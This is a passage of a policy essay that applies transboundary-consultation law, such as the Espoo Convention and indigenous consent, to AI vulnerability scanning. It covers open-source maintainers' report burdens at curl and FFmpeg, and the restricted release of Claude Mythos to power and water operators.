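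When an MP asked about the 2016 finding, the energy minister Andrea Leadsom replied that the committee's recommendations were still subject to adoption by the Parties, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hinkley Point C Power Station* (2016). In March 2017 The Energy Mix reported that a UN committee had asked Britain to suspend work, but Britain kept building. The Parties did not endorse the recommendations that June, and they did not adopt a decision on Britain's compliance until February 2019, almost six years after the approval. They voted on it, although they usually decide by consensus, according to the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2019).

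The neighbours eventually got a consultation. BEIS's *Espoo Implementation Committee Recommendations* (2017), a letter from the British energy ministry to Germany, denied any breach but offered 12 weeks for comments. The ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses and its reply to any substantial issues. If the responses revealed a likely significant effect, the ministry would look at how regulators might deal with it, but it did not offer to reconsider the approval.

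In Ireland the consultation opened in February 2018. Fingal County Council's *Notice of Transboundary Environmental Public Consultation* (2018) told residents they could read the documents online or at their council's planning office and comment until 17 April. The councils would forward the comments to London without replying individually. This process would have been reasonable in 2012, but by 2018 the plant was under construction, and comments on whether to build it had little chance of changing anything.

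The dispute may have improved later practice. Britain notified Ireland of its next nuclear plant, Sizewell C, in July 2020, after receiving the application, and decided on it two years later, as Louth County Council's *Transboundary Environmental Consultation Sizewell C nuclear power station, Suffolk, UK* shows. But other governments have made the same mistake. France extended the life of an old reactor at Tricastin in 2023 without consulting its neighbours, and the committee found it in breach in November 2025, according to Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025). The Parties had to confirm that finding too, and the United Nations scheduled their next meeting for 1–4 December 2026 in Geneva.

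### Consent on indigenous land

Under the Espoo Convention, the government that wants the project makes the decision. Indigenous peoples have won a stronger rule for projects on their land, although governments dispute how strong it is. Under the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), a state must consult them in good faith "in order to obtain" their free, prior and informed consent. This means nobody may coerce them, the consultation must come before the approval, and they must know what the project involves.

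The phrase "in order to obtain" can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a state must try sincerely to reach agreement but may go ahead if it fails. The United States took this view when it endorsed the Declaration in 2010, calling for meaningful consultation with tribal leaders but "not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". On the second, a project without consent is unlawful. The Declaration does require consent before a state relocates indigenous peoples or stores hazardous materials on their land.

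In 2009, James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on indigenous rights, rejected a general veto but argued that the more serious and direct the effects on a people, the stronger the case for requiring their consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ruled similarly in a 2007 case about logging and mining on the land of the Saramaka people in Suriname, requiring consultation for ordinary projects and consent for large ones with a major impact.

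Many advocates object to the word "veto" because a homeowner who refuses to sell isn't said to have vetoed the buyer's plans. That is a fair point, and it also helps with AI agents. A waterworks has no claim to self-determination, but an agent that enters its computers is more like a mine on its land than a factory across the river. Consent is the natural rule in that case, and computer crime law already usually requires it. When a company releases a model that strangers might use against the waterworks, the waterworks is more like the people downwind of Hinkley Point, and consultation seems a better fit.

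A consent rule also depends on who gives consent. In the Philippines, the law has since 1997 forbidden agencies to license a mine on ancestral land without a certificate that the community agreed. Critics there have accused companies of getting signatures from leaders the community did not recognise. An AI company could do much the same by getting permission from whichever contractor was easiest to reach.

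### A threshold for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed impact assessments for software. In 2017 the law professor Andrew Selbst suggested that police forces publish "algorithmic impact statements", modelled on NEPA, before they adopt tools that predict crime. A year later the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed that public agencies announce their automated decision systems, assess them and take comments. Both proposals concern software that makes decisions about people, so applying the environmental rules to an agent that accesses someone else's computer requires some extrapolation.

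Rules for scanning campaigns could start with something like a categorical exclusion. A scan would need no individual notice if it sends each address one scripted probe from a labelled source, tries no passwords and stays below a set rate. The rules could also include a list, like Espoo's, of activities that always count as significant: trying a password, sending a command to operational technology, or letting an agent improvise its messages to machines that run critical infrastructure.

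The list matters because a company that screens its own campaign has the same incentive as Britain had at Hinkley Point. The company may also consider only the likelihood of harm to each system separately. If an agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping a pump at each utility, each test would look safe. Across 400 utilities, the chance of stopping at least one pump, which might supply a hospital, would be about 4%. Espoo's list doesn't remove this problem, because even a listed project requires notice only if it is likely to have a significant effect. For AI agents, being on the list should probably be enough to require notice.

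Most of the notice's contents could come from Espoo. It would list the machines the agent might contact and when, the worst plausible outcome, the decisions the company has yet to make, and the deadline for the utility's reply. It should also include a phone number for someone who can stop the agent. Twelve weeks seems too long for a test of a few control screens, and two or three would probably be enough.

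Espoo's rule on silence would be a bad model for anything beyond a harmless survey. A government has a ministry to handle its letters, so its silence probably means it isn't interested. A small utility's silence is much weaker evidence of what it wants, as with opt-outs from scanning.

A company releasing a model can't list the systems that its customers might attack, so it could base the threshold for notice on the model's abilities instead. It would have to give notice if the model, in tests on replicas, could break into equipment like a water utility's with little expert help, and did so clearly better than models that anyone can already use. Under the Espoo Convention, notice reaches millions of people through their government, which passes the documents on to them. An AI company could similarly write to regulators and trade bodies. The company's draft assessment would compare a general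 release with realistic alternatives, such as stronger safeguards or a delay while operators repair known flaws.

A rule of this kind would have to explicitly count attacks by users as effects of the release. Otherwise the company could argue, much as the Utah railway's supporters did about refineries, that other people's later actions are a separate matter. The argument would be weaker for an AI company than for the Board, because the company chooses the safeguards and can cut off a customer, while the Board had no power over refineries.

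Publishing the whole assessment could help attackers, since it would describe what the model can break into. A similar problem arose under NEPA in 1981, when the Supreme Court ruled that the US Navy did not have to publish an environmental impact statement about storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii, because the information was secret, but might still have to study the effects internally. An AI company could show the full assessment to a few trusted representatives of the operators and publish a summary, though small utilities would then depend on representatives they had not chosen.

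## Open-source maintainers and AI bug-hunting

Deciding what to publish about flaws in open-source software, and when, is also difficult. Open licences already allow searching the code for flaws, so an AI agent can study a copy for weeks without contacting the project. Maintainers can't complain of an intrusion, but they can complain about the work of reading every report and the deadline that usually comes with it.

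### Ninety days

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives maintainers time to write a patch before a flaw becomes public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its bug-hunting, flaws are usually published 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. The deadline exists because some software companies used to delay acting on reports while their customers kept running the flawed software.

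Handling bug reports can be a lot of work for maintainers. curl is a free program and code library that moves data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, by curl's founder and lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2025), describes how the project handles reports. They arrive through HackerOne, a website for private bug reports, and on average someone answers within an hour. Members of a seven-person security team then spend hours to days checking whether the report is right. If it is, they agree on a severity with the reporter (low, medium, high or critical), write a patch and prepare a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws. Most reports turned out not to describe a security flaw. In September 2025 the team was getting three or four reports a week.

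The 90-day deadline suits that pace. But it applies to each report separately, so a maintainer who receives 40 reports in one day has 90 days to handle them all, the same as for one.

### FFmpeg and Big Sleep

In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg, an audio and video package that Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and many other products use. Volunteers write nearly all of it. The flaw was in the decoder for a video format that LucasArts used in the 1990s. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, it affected the first 10 to 20 frames of the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II*. FFmpeg's developers fixed the flaw but called the finding "CVE slop". In late October they asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to "run AI to find security issues in people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix them.

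It's FOSS saw the timing as part of the problem. Under its Reporting Transparency policy, Google announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, and the 90 days run whether or not anyone has written a patch.

Google has a reasonable case on both points. A flaw in an old game's decoder can endanger people who have never played the game, because FFmpeg normally detects a file's format automatically. An attacker could send someone a file in the LucasArts format and wait for the victim's software to open it. When Google's security researchers introduced the one-week announcement as a trial in July 2025, they said that fixes in a shared project often take a long time to reach the products that use it, and that early notice would help those products' makers prepare. The announcement names the project and the dates but gives no technical details, so it would give an attacker little help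 in finding the flaw in a package that handles hundreds of formats.

The volunteers' case is about who should do the repair work. Google relies on FFmpeg, employs people who could write the patch and had already paid for the search. Reporting the flaw was clearly better than keeping quiet, but it is hard to see why Google should leave the repair to unpaid volunteers. The developers could have saved themselves work by turning off rarely used decoders by default instead of fixing every bug of this kind, though this would have annoyed a few owners of old games.

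### False reports, then real ones

For a long time, curl's main problem was reports of flaws that didn't exist. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) recounts a talk in which Stenberg described one such report from May 2025. It came with a demonstration and pages of debugging output, but the function it named wasn't in curl and the output was fake. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had dropped from one in six to one in 20 or 30.

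He tried several remedies. A form asked reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. Shaming people in public worked a little. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's promise to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting its time.

Stenberg suspected that people were doing it for the money. curl paid rewards of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. The scheme started in April 2019, and Stenberg wrote in *cURL and libcurl* that it had brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. That is roughly $1,200 each, which seems a bargain, so curl gave up something valuable when he stopped the payments on 31 January 2026.

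Ending the rewards seemed to make little difference at first. But Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* notes that by April, Stenberg was writing that false reports were no longer a problem. By then, the share of confirmed flaws had passed its 2024 level. The change may have helped, but the tools had also improved. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

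The real reports were harder to cope with because nobody could dismiss them. In May 2026, Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that they were arriving more than once a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He was spending almost all his days on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He wrote that the team could have ignored the reports but felt responsible for software that runs on so many devices.

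That spring Anthropic had restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. It offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports many of them. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argued that only organisations with large budgets had been able to afford the best security tools, and that maintainers should get them free. Stenberg accepted the offer, waited for weeks, and eventually agreed to let someone else run the scan for him.

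The results arrived on 6 May. The scan covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team spent some hours on them and confirmed one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about 20 further bugs, with barely any false alarms. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", although he considered AI scanners in general much better than traditional ones. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so few easy bugs were left for Mythos to find.

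His verdict looks a bit hasty now. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw in curl found with the company's new scanning tool. *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) describes it as one of curl's worst in a long time. If a program uploaded data to a malicious server, the server could run its own code on the victim's machine, though only under a long list of unlikely conditions. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, the first to get that rating since October 2023, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The May scan had covered the same part of curl, the code for the HTTP/2 web protocol, and had found no memory errors anywhere. Either that scan missed the flaw or it was introduced later.

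In October the rate reached about ten reports a day. In *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) gave this as the reason for a drastic change. Since 26 October, curl has kept only reports of high or critical severity private and put the rest on its public issue list, where anyone can help check them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that more than 90% of recent submissions would have gone on the public list.

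Attackers can read the list too. Stenberg accepts that they get slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, which puts curl's users at greater risk, and sees no way to avoid it. A few more weeks of exposure would make little difference to a waterworks that updates its equipment's software once a year, but it does reduce protection for a company that installs each release on the day it comes out, and neither was asked about it.

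In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Bressers (2026) wants other projects to adopt similar policies. The case for these policies is strongest where several people's tools keep finding the same flaws, because keeping a flaw secret protects nobody when many strangers already know about it. That seems to be happening. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication" on its security mailing list because different people were finding the same things with the same tools.

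### Counting the work

curl has several experienced maintainers, and some of them get paid. Most projects have one maintainer, often working in spare time. Anthropic's published counts give some idea of what AI bug-hunting asks of them. By 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had produced 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12% of those reported.

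The 94% figure doesn't apply to most of what maintainers received. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. The figure also includes duplicates of known bugs and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. The outside firms work for Anthropic, which calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

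The 12% is also hard to interpret. Some reports were only days old, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic can miss those fixes. Maintainers may also have decided that many of the bugs didn't matter. But lack of time is clearly part of the reason, because Anthropic wrote in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At that point, serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, presumably not counting those still unpatched.

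Anthropic has a growing backlog of unreported findings. The outside firms have confirmed about 4,100 more findings than the company has reported after review. Some will be duplicates, but Anthropic says many real bugs remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. The list of these bugs would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* quotes Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, on reports that take a maintainer "two to eight hours" each. At that rate, the 5,087 reports would take roughly 10,000 to 41,000 hours, or five to 20 years of full-time work. If they were spread evenly, each of the 680 projects would get seven or eight reports and need 15 to 60 hours to handle them. A volunteer working five hours a week would need three to 12 of the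 roughly 13 weeks in a 90-day period.

This is a crude estimate. Robinson's "if it takes" introduced a supposition, not a measurement, and he was talking about vague reports from people who often couldn't answer questions about them. A careful report with a working demonstration could take less time to check, while a hard bug could take much longer to fix. The reports also aren't spread evenly. The total leaves out reports from every other company and amateur with an AI model, and some of Anthropic's own. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the count fell between October and November because the company had reported many flaws more than once and stopped counting the repeats. Maintainers had presumably spent time on some of those too.

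Robinson also estimated that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month. On average, Anthropic alone sent each project more reports than a less popular project used to get in half a year.

### Ways to lighten the load

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends enrolled projects whatever its models find, without waiting for human review. Some projects had asked for unreviewed findings, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*. Maintainers join by requesting that their project be added. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suited to established, important projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

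The service that Anthropic calls opt-in lets maintainers choose only whether to receive faster reports. The company also scans open-source software under its ordinary disclosure process, whether or not a project enrols. Tong reported the serious flaw in curl about six weeks before curl joined.

curl's first delivery came on 5 November, in an automated email with 45 reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis had rated one of them medium and the rest low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers worked hard for days and confirmed five, all low. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no bug at all. The last report had things backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 pointed to a real problem, but only one in nine to a security flaw. The second figure is partly curl's doing, since the project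 had recently raised its bar for what counts as one. Stenberg added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial, which is a choice it doesn't have about reports from strangers.

The Apache Software Foundation, home to many widely used projects, involved its maintainers earlier, before it scanned anything. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how it invited them to prepare threat models. A threat model sets out which parts of a program matter most, what the program trusts by design and which problems are someone else's responsibility. Committees responsible for more than 180 code repositories took part, and the foundation's security staff checked each model. In August 2026, the foundation scanned 230 repositories in three days with Claude Mythos 5. It sent sensitive findings privately to the project concerned. Critical findings came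 with a drafted and separately reviewed patch, and each committee makes repairs on its own timetable.

This seems the best of the arrangements, because it consults maintainers while they can still influence what the scanner looks for. A threat model might have spared curl three of the five claims in May, because they concerned behaviour curl had already documented. Apache found that scans with a threat model cost about a fifth less, but it hasn't published how many findings were wrong or how much time the committees spent. It apparently scanned some repositories whose maintainers had not prepared a threat model, since 230 is well above 180. A lone maintainer also has no security staff to do this work.

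Torvalds wants people who find a bug with AI to send a patch too. In February Stenberg thought AI-written patches were never good. By November some of those from OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, though most fixes still took human effort. Maintainers also have to check a stranger's patch carefully, as kernel developers learned from the Minnesota experiment. It helps if the finder stays involved. The security firm Aisle used AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Its employees also wrote several dozen changes to the code themselves, and Stenberg says all his experiences with them have been good.

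Money could also help. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help maintainers, on top of $4 million it had already donated to open-source security groups. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers", because free use of a model mostly helps projects that already have people to run it. At $75 an hour, the 10,000 to 41,000 hours estimated above would cost between $0.8 million and $3 million, less than a tenth of the credits' face value, so Anthropic could probably afford to pay maintainers for the time they spend on its reports. Paying them wouldn't quickly produce more people who understand a project's code, but it would let some existing maintainers give up other work.

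Projects can set their own rules. curl refuses emailed reports, tells people not to paste in long AI-written explanations, and limits each contributor to two open code changes at a time. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, now requires a working demonstration with each report to its own bounty programme. Such rules take little effort to set and return some of the work to the finder, though they may filter out less than they used to. Stenberg says producing a demonstration once took real effort and now takes "a prompt or two", so a good one no longer proves that a person has thought about the report.

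### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers, the companies that sell products containing software. The maker of a pump controller that contains curl would count as one. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects a product's security. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

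A volunteer who publishes code without doing business with it has no duties under the Act. It places a few duties on open-source stewards, which are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. According to The Next Web, stewards must keep a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited flaws and cooperate with the authorities that supervise the market. They are exempt from penalties. The Apache Software Foundation fits the description of a steward well, but curl probably doesn't, because it isn't a legal entity and belongs to no larger organisation.

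The Act does not require a flaw that an AI model finds in a laboratory to be reported until an attacker exploits it, so it has done little so far about the large number of reports that maintainers receive. It may have more effect from December 2027, when a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. A popular project might then hear about the same flaw from 50 manufacturers, but at least some of them should send a patch.

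### Whether a maintainer may refuse

Someone who publishes code under an open licence can't forbid others from scanning it, because the licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose. A ban would stop only people willing to obey it, not attackers, who can run the same models. Stenberg warned in May that projects which don't scan their own code leave attackers time to find the flaws first. He also reasoned that if curl hadn't asked for Anthropic's 45 findings, somebody else would probably have sent them.

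The argument that attackers could find the same flaws is strong for serious flaws but weak for the rest. Attackers want flaws they can exploit in practice, and have little use for a bug that appears only when a program combines options nobody uses together. Stenberg says many of the new reports are about bugs like that. The fact that attackers could find them too isn't much of a reason to take up a volunteer's time. If several people are already running the same tools on the same code, another scan may add little except duplicates.

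So a maintainer can't reasonably refuse the scan but should be able to refuse many of the reports, such as those that are unreviewed or about trivial flaws. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, so volunteers are free to refuse serious reports too. In that case the finder should warn the companies that ship the code before publishing anything.

Refusing altogether is difficult. If curl declines to give a real vulnerability a CVE, an appeals process lets someone else assign one, and the project has to deal with it anyway. Maintainers can still quit. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Daniel's week October 16, 2026* that the current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl supports, will stop work on it in April 2027. He gives no reason, but doubts that a new team will appear in time.

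Maintainers should also have a say in the deadline. At two to eight hours each, 45 reports would take 90 to 360 hours, and a volunteer with five hours a week has about 65 hours before the 90 days run out. The sender could hold back the minor findings until the maintainer has dealt with the serious ones. Anthropic says it already considers severity and a maintainer's workload when it contacts projects. Waiting puts operators at risk if they run the flawed code without knowing it, such as a waterworks with curl in its pump controllers. That risk is tolerable for a bug that almost nobody could exploit, but a flaw like the one Tong reported in September should go to the maintainer the same day.

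## Power and water operators and the restricted release of Claude Mythos

When an open-source maintainer fixes a flaw, a waterworks that has the code in its pump controllers must wait for the controller's maker to release an update that includes the fix, and then for a time when it can stop the pumps to install it. Power companies have the same problem. Both had a lot at stake in April 2026, when Anthropic chose which organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws before attackers had anything similar.

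### Fragile controllers and slow repairs

Many times a second, the small computer that runs a pump reads its sensors, runs its control program and sets the pump's speed. Manufacturers designed many older models to exchange a few kinds of message with known machines on a closed network. An unexpected message, or too many messages at once, can crash the software that handles them, and on some models this also stops the control program.

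The 2015 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to securing industrial control systems gives examples of network tests that disrupted industrial systems. During a ping sweep, which checks only whether each machine on a network responds, a nine-foot robotic arm that had been on standby swung 180 degrees. In a chip factory, another sweep froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A gas utility hired consultants to test its office network, but they strayed into the control network and locked it up. The utility couldn't send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

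These incidents are old, and newer controllers are probably sturdier. But NIST puts the working life of control equipment at 10 to 15 years, and some plants keep it much longer. A ping is about as small as the single probe ZMap sends, so the argument that an operator has accepted one harmless probe is weaker for a treatment plant than for a website. The gas utility had agreed to a test, but it also needed a barrier to keep the testers out of the control network.

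Repairs carry similar risks. NIST advises operators to test patches thoroughly before installing them and notes that operators often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* reports that much of the equipment is old and under the vendor's control, so a utility may be unable to patch it alone. Sometimes a regulator also has to approve the change, as with some safety systems in nuclear plants.

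Suppose a vendor takes three months to test a patch, and a utility stops its pumps for maintenance once a year. The utility will then wait another six months on average for the next stop, so it will install the patch about nine months after the maintainer wrote it. Under the usual disclosure timetable, the details of the flaw come out about 45 days after the patch, so they would be public for more than seven months before the utility fixed it.

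The utility may not know it has the flaw. Joshua Corman, who leads a project on water and hospitals at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, testified to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Corman (2026) said in *Research-Driven Resilience* that many of the flaws AI models find may be in open-source code inside control equipment, and that the industry poorly understands what code each product contains.

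### The first fifty organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic named 11 outside partners, mostly large technology and security companies such as Microsoft, Apple, Google and CrowdStrike, along with the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash that machine.

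Anthropic seems to have chosen the members itself. It described the unnamed members as organisations that build or maintain critical software, but in its announcement it did not describe a selection procedure or mention consulting utilities. The company had been discussing the model with US officials, who may have influenced the list.

Nine days later, WaterISAC sent its members in the water sector a notice, *Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), which summarised public reporting and a briefing by security professionals. WaterISAC noted that old operational technology put the sector at particular risk. The sector's experts had apparently heard about the model at the same time as everyone else.

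Four people who spoke anonymously told Nextgov/FCW that by May equipment makers and their trade groups were pressing for access. One said that the people who chose the first group "weren't thinking in those terms". The makers had a pressing reason to want help, because the government had warned in April that Iranian-backed hackers were disrupting control systems in several sectors through equipment made by Rockwell Automation. American Water, one of the largest US water utilities, had met the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, to discuss Mythos.

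Corman told Congress that Glasswing's early access had not included any vendors of industrial control systems. Anthropic named so few members that outsiders can't easily check this, but the company later acknowledged that the first group had not represented power and water well. Corman added that the problem extended beyond Anthropic because most cybersecurity work focuses on office technology and the largest companies.

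There is a good case for starting with a small group. Mythos can exploit flaws as well as find them, and each organisation with direct access gives attackers another opportunity to steal a password or bribe an employee. If each had a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an attacker in, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 50 organisations. If all 53,000 of America's community water systems had access, it would be practically certain. The first members also make software almost everyone uses, so a repair to Windows or Linux eventually reaches many utilities too.

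This argument justifies keeping the group small, but not leaving out the makers of control equipment. On the same assumption, adding five of them would have raised the risk of a leak from 5% to a little over 5%. A handful of manufacturers supply a large share of the world's controllers, and they need more time than a browser company to get a fix to customers, so they needed a head start as much as anyone.

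David Mussington, a former senior official at CISA, doubts that restricting the model achieved much. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he points to researchers who organised copies of a freely available, moderately capable model into a team and found ten unknown flaws in Google Chrome. But his article also reports that Mythos produced working exploits 181 times in a test on the Firefox browser, compared with two for the previous generation. A gap that large suggests that it was worth restricting access to the model for a while, even if attackers could do some of the same work without it.

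### A hundred and fifty more

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion for this group: a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

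A criterion based on the number of people affected favours vendors. American Water serves about 14 million people, and most water utilities serve a few thousand. A company that makes controllers for thousands of plants could easily affect 100 million. That seems a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because a manufacturer's fix can protect all of its customers. But a small town's waterworks then has to rely on others to use the model well.

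Anthropic wrote that it had expanded the programme after working closely for several weeks with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not name utilities, though some may have taken part through one of those groups. The equipment makers' complaints may also have had an effect, since the new members came from the sectors that had been asking for access, but Anthropic might have chosen them anyway.

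Even with the additions, Glasswing had about 200 members. If all of them had been American community water systems, the programme would have covered 0.4% of those systems. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to eventually need the most advanced tools.

Most small utilities could do little with access to Mythos. Mussington, who worked with such operators for years at CISA, says they have no security teams capable of running tools like it. According to Corman, 57% of water operators expect to retire within ten years, and only about 420 of the 53,000 community water systems belong to WaterISAC. A plant manager with access could perhaps ask Mythos to review the firewall settings, but if it found a flaw in a pump controller, the manager would usually have to report it to the vendor and wait for a fix.

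Mussington suggests providing access through the federal agency responsible for each sector, which for water is the EPA. An agency could run scans for many utilities at once and explain the results. This would require staff and probably money, and the EPA has limited power over utilities' cybersecurity. It would still be more realistic than expecting each of 53,000 utilities to hire an AI specialist.

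In August Anthropic offered a different solution. It argued that the greatest risk comes from people who can give the model any instruction, and that the risk is much lower when users receive only a particular output, such as a patch or an alert. It began working with security companies to build Mythos 5, the model's successor, into products that utilities and hospitals already use. A small utility that could afford such a product would get some of the benefit without running the model.

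### Gold Eagle and the October programme

A US executive order of 2 June created a central channel through which infrastructure operators could communicate with the government and AI companies about flaws, according to S&P Global (2026). It also directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that would use models such as Mythos and send federal agencies and private companies prioritised warnings and advice on repairs.

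A clearinghouse could save utilities a lot of work by removing duplicate reports and ranking the rest. Its value to a small utility depends on whether a warning names the equipment and suggests something staff can do that day, such as disconnecting a controller from the internet. Operators could also use the clearinghouse to report problems, such as a patch that makes a certain controller freeze. The patch's developers might otherwise learn of the problem only after several plants had installed it.

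On 8 October Anthropic announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, reports that Anthropic will provide models, threat research and on-site engineers to companies that already protect infrastructure, which will look for flaws in their customers' systems and fix them. The 11 founding partners include the industrial security specialists Dragos and Nozomi Networks and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Rockwell joined the program six months after Glasswing began, although it may have had access earlier as one of the Glasswing members Anthropic did not name.

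This looks much better suited to power and water than Glasswing was in April. A Rockwell engineer knows which of the company's controllers can restart safely, information Mythos may lack. But none of the founding partners is a utility. Sabin also notes that it is unclear how partners will test fixes without disrupting a plant, or who will pay for the computing. The partners can settle both questions with each customer by contract, which gives the customer a chance to refuse. A utility that can't afford the contract gets neither the protection nor a say in how it works.

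### Access, warnings and influence

Operators have mostly asked for access to the model, and have gradually received more. Access is clearly useful to large utilities and equipment makers. Small utilities would probably benefit more from warnings about what the model has found in their equipment. Gold Eagle may supply such warnings, and the vendors in Anthropic's programmes can send them directly to customers.

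There have been many general warnings, but they are less useful. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks with AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that the signatories expected hospitals and water treatment plants to be among the targets. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI that exploits longstanding weaknesses. Many plant managers would agree, but the warning doesn't give them money for new controllers. It is also a little awkward for AI companies to tell utilities to hurry when those companies decide how soon to release stronger models.

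Operators have almost no formal influence over those decisions. In early May the administration called in the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX to discuss Mythos, and proposed compulsory vetting of new models before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Mussington's account mentions no utility executive at the meeting. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that officials did encourage utility executives and AI developers to discuss what the new models meant for the energy sector. Utilities could have raised concerns in those talks, but nobody had a duty to answer them before releasing a model.

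The government has a good deal of influence over releases. It issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related Anthropic model, which Anthropic was offering again in some form by August. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. An official involved could ask how a release would affect waterworks, but if the talks are secret, a waterworks can't tell whether anyone asked, or correct a mistaken answer.

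Companies also restrict models voluntarily. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Choosing those testers raises the same problem as choosing Glasswing's members. Utilities would have more influence if a company had to publish draft selection criteria and respond to comments before choosing anyone.

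Proposed legislation would increase the government's power more than the operators'. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, companies could not release the most advanced models without taking part in a federal testing programme. The testing would cover threats to critical infrastructure, but the people who run that infrastructure would have no vote on a release and no right to an answer. An agency's power to block a model helps a utility only if the agency listens to utilities, and the bill could easily require that by adding a consultation period.

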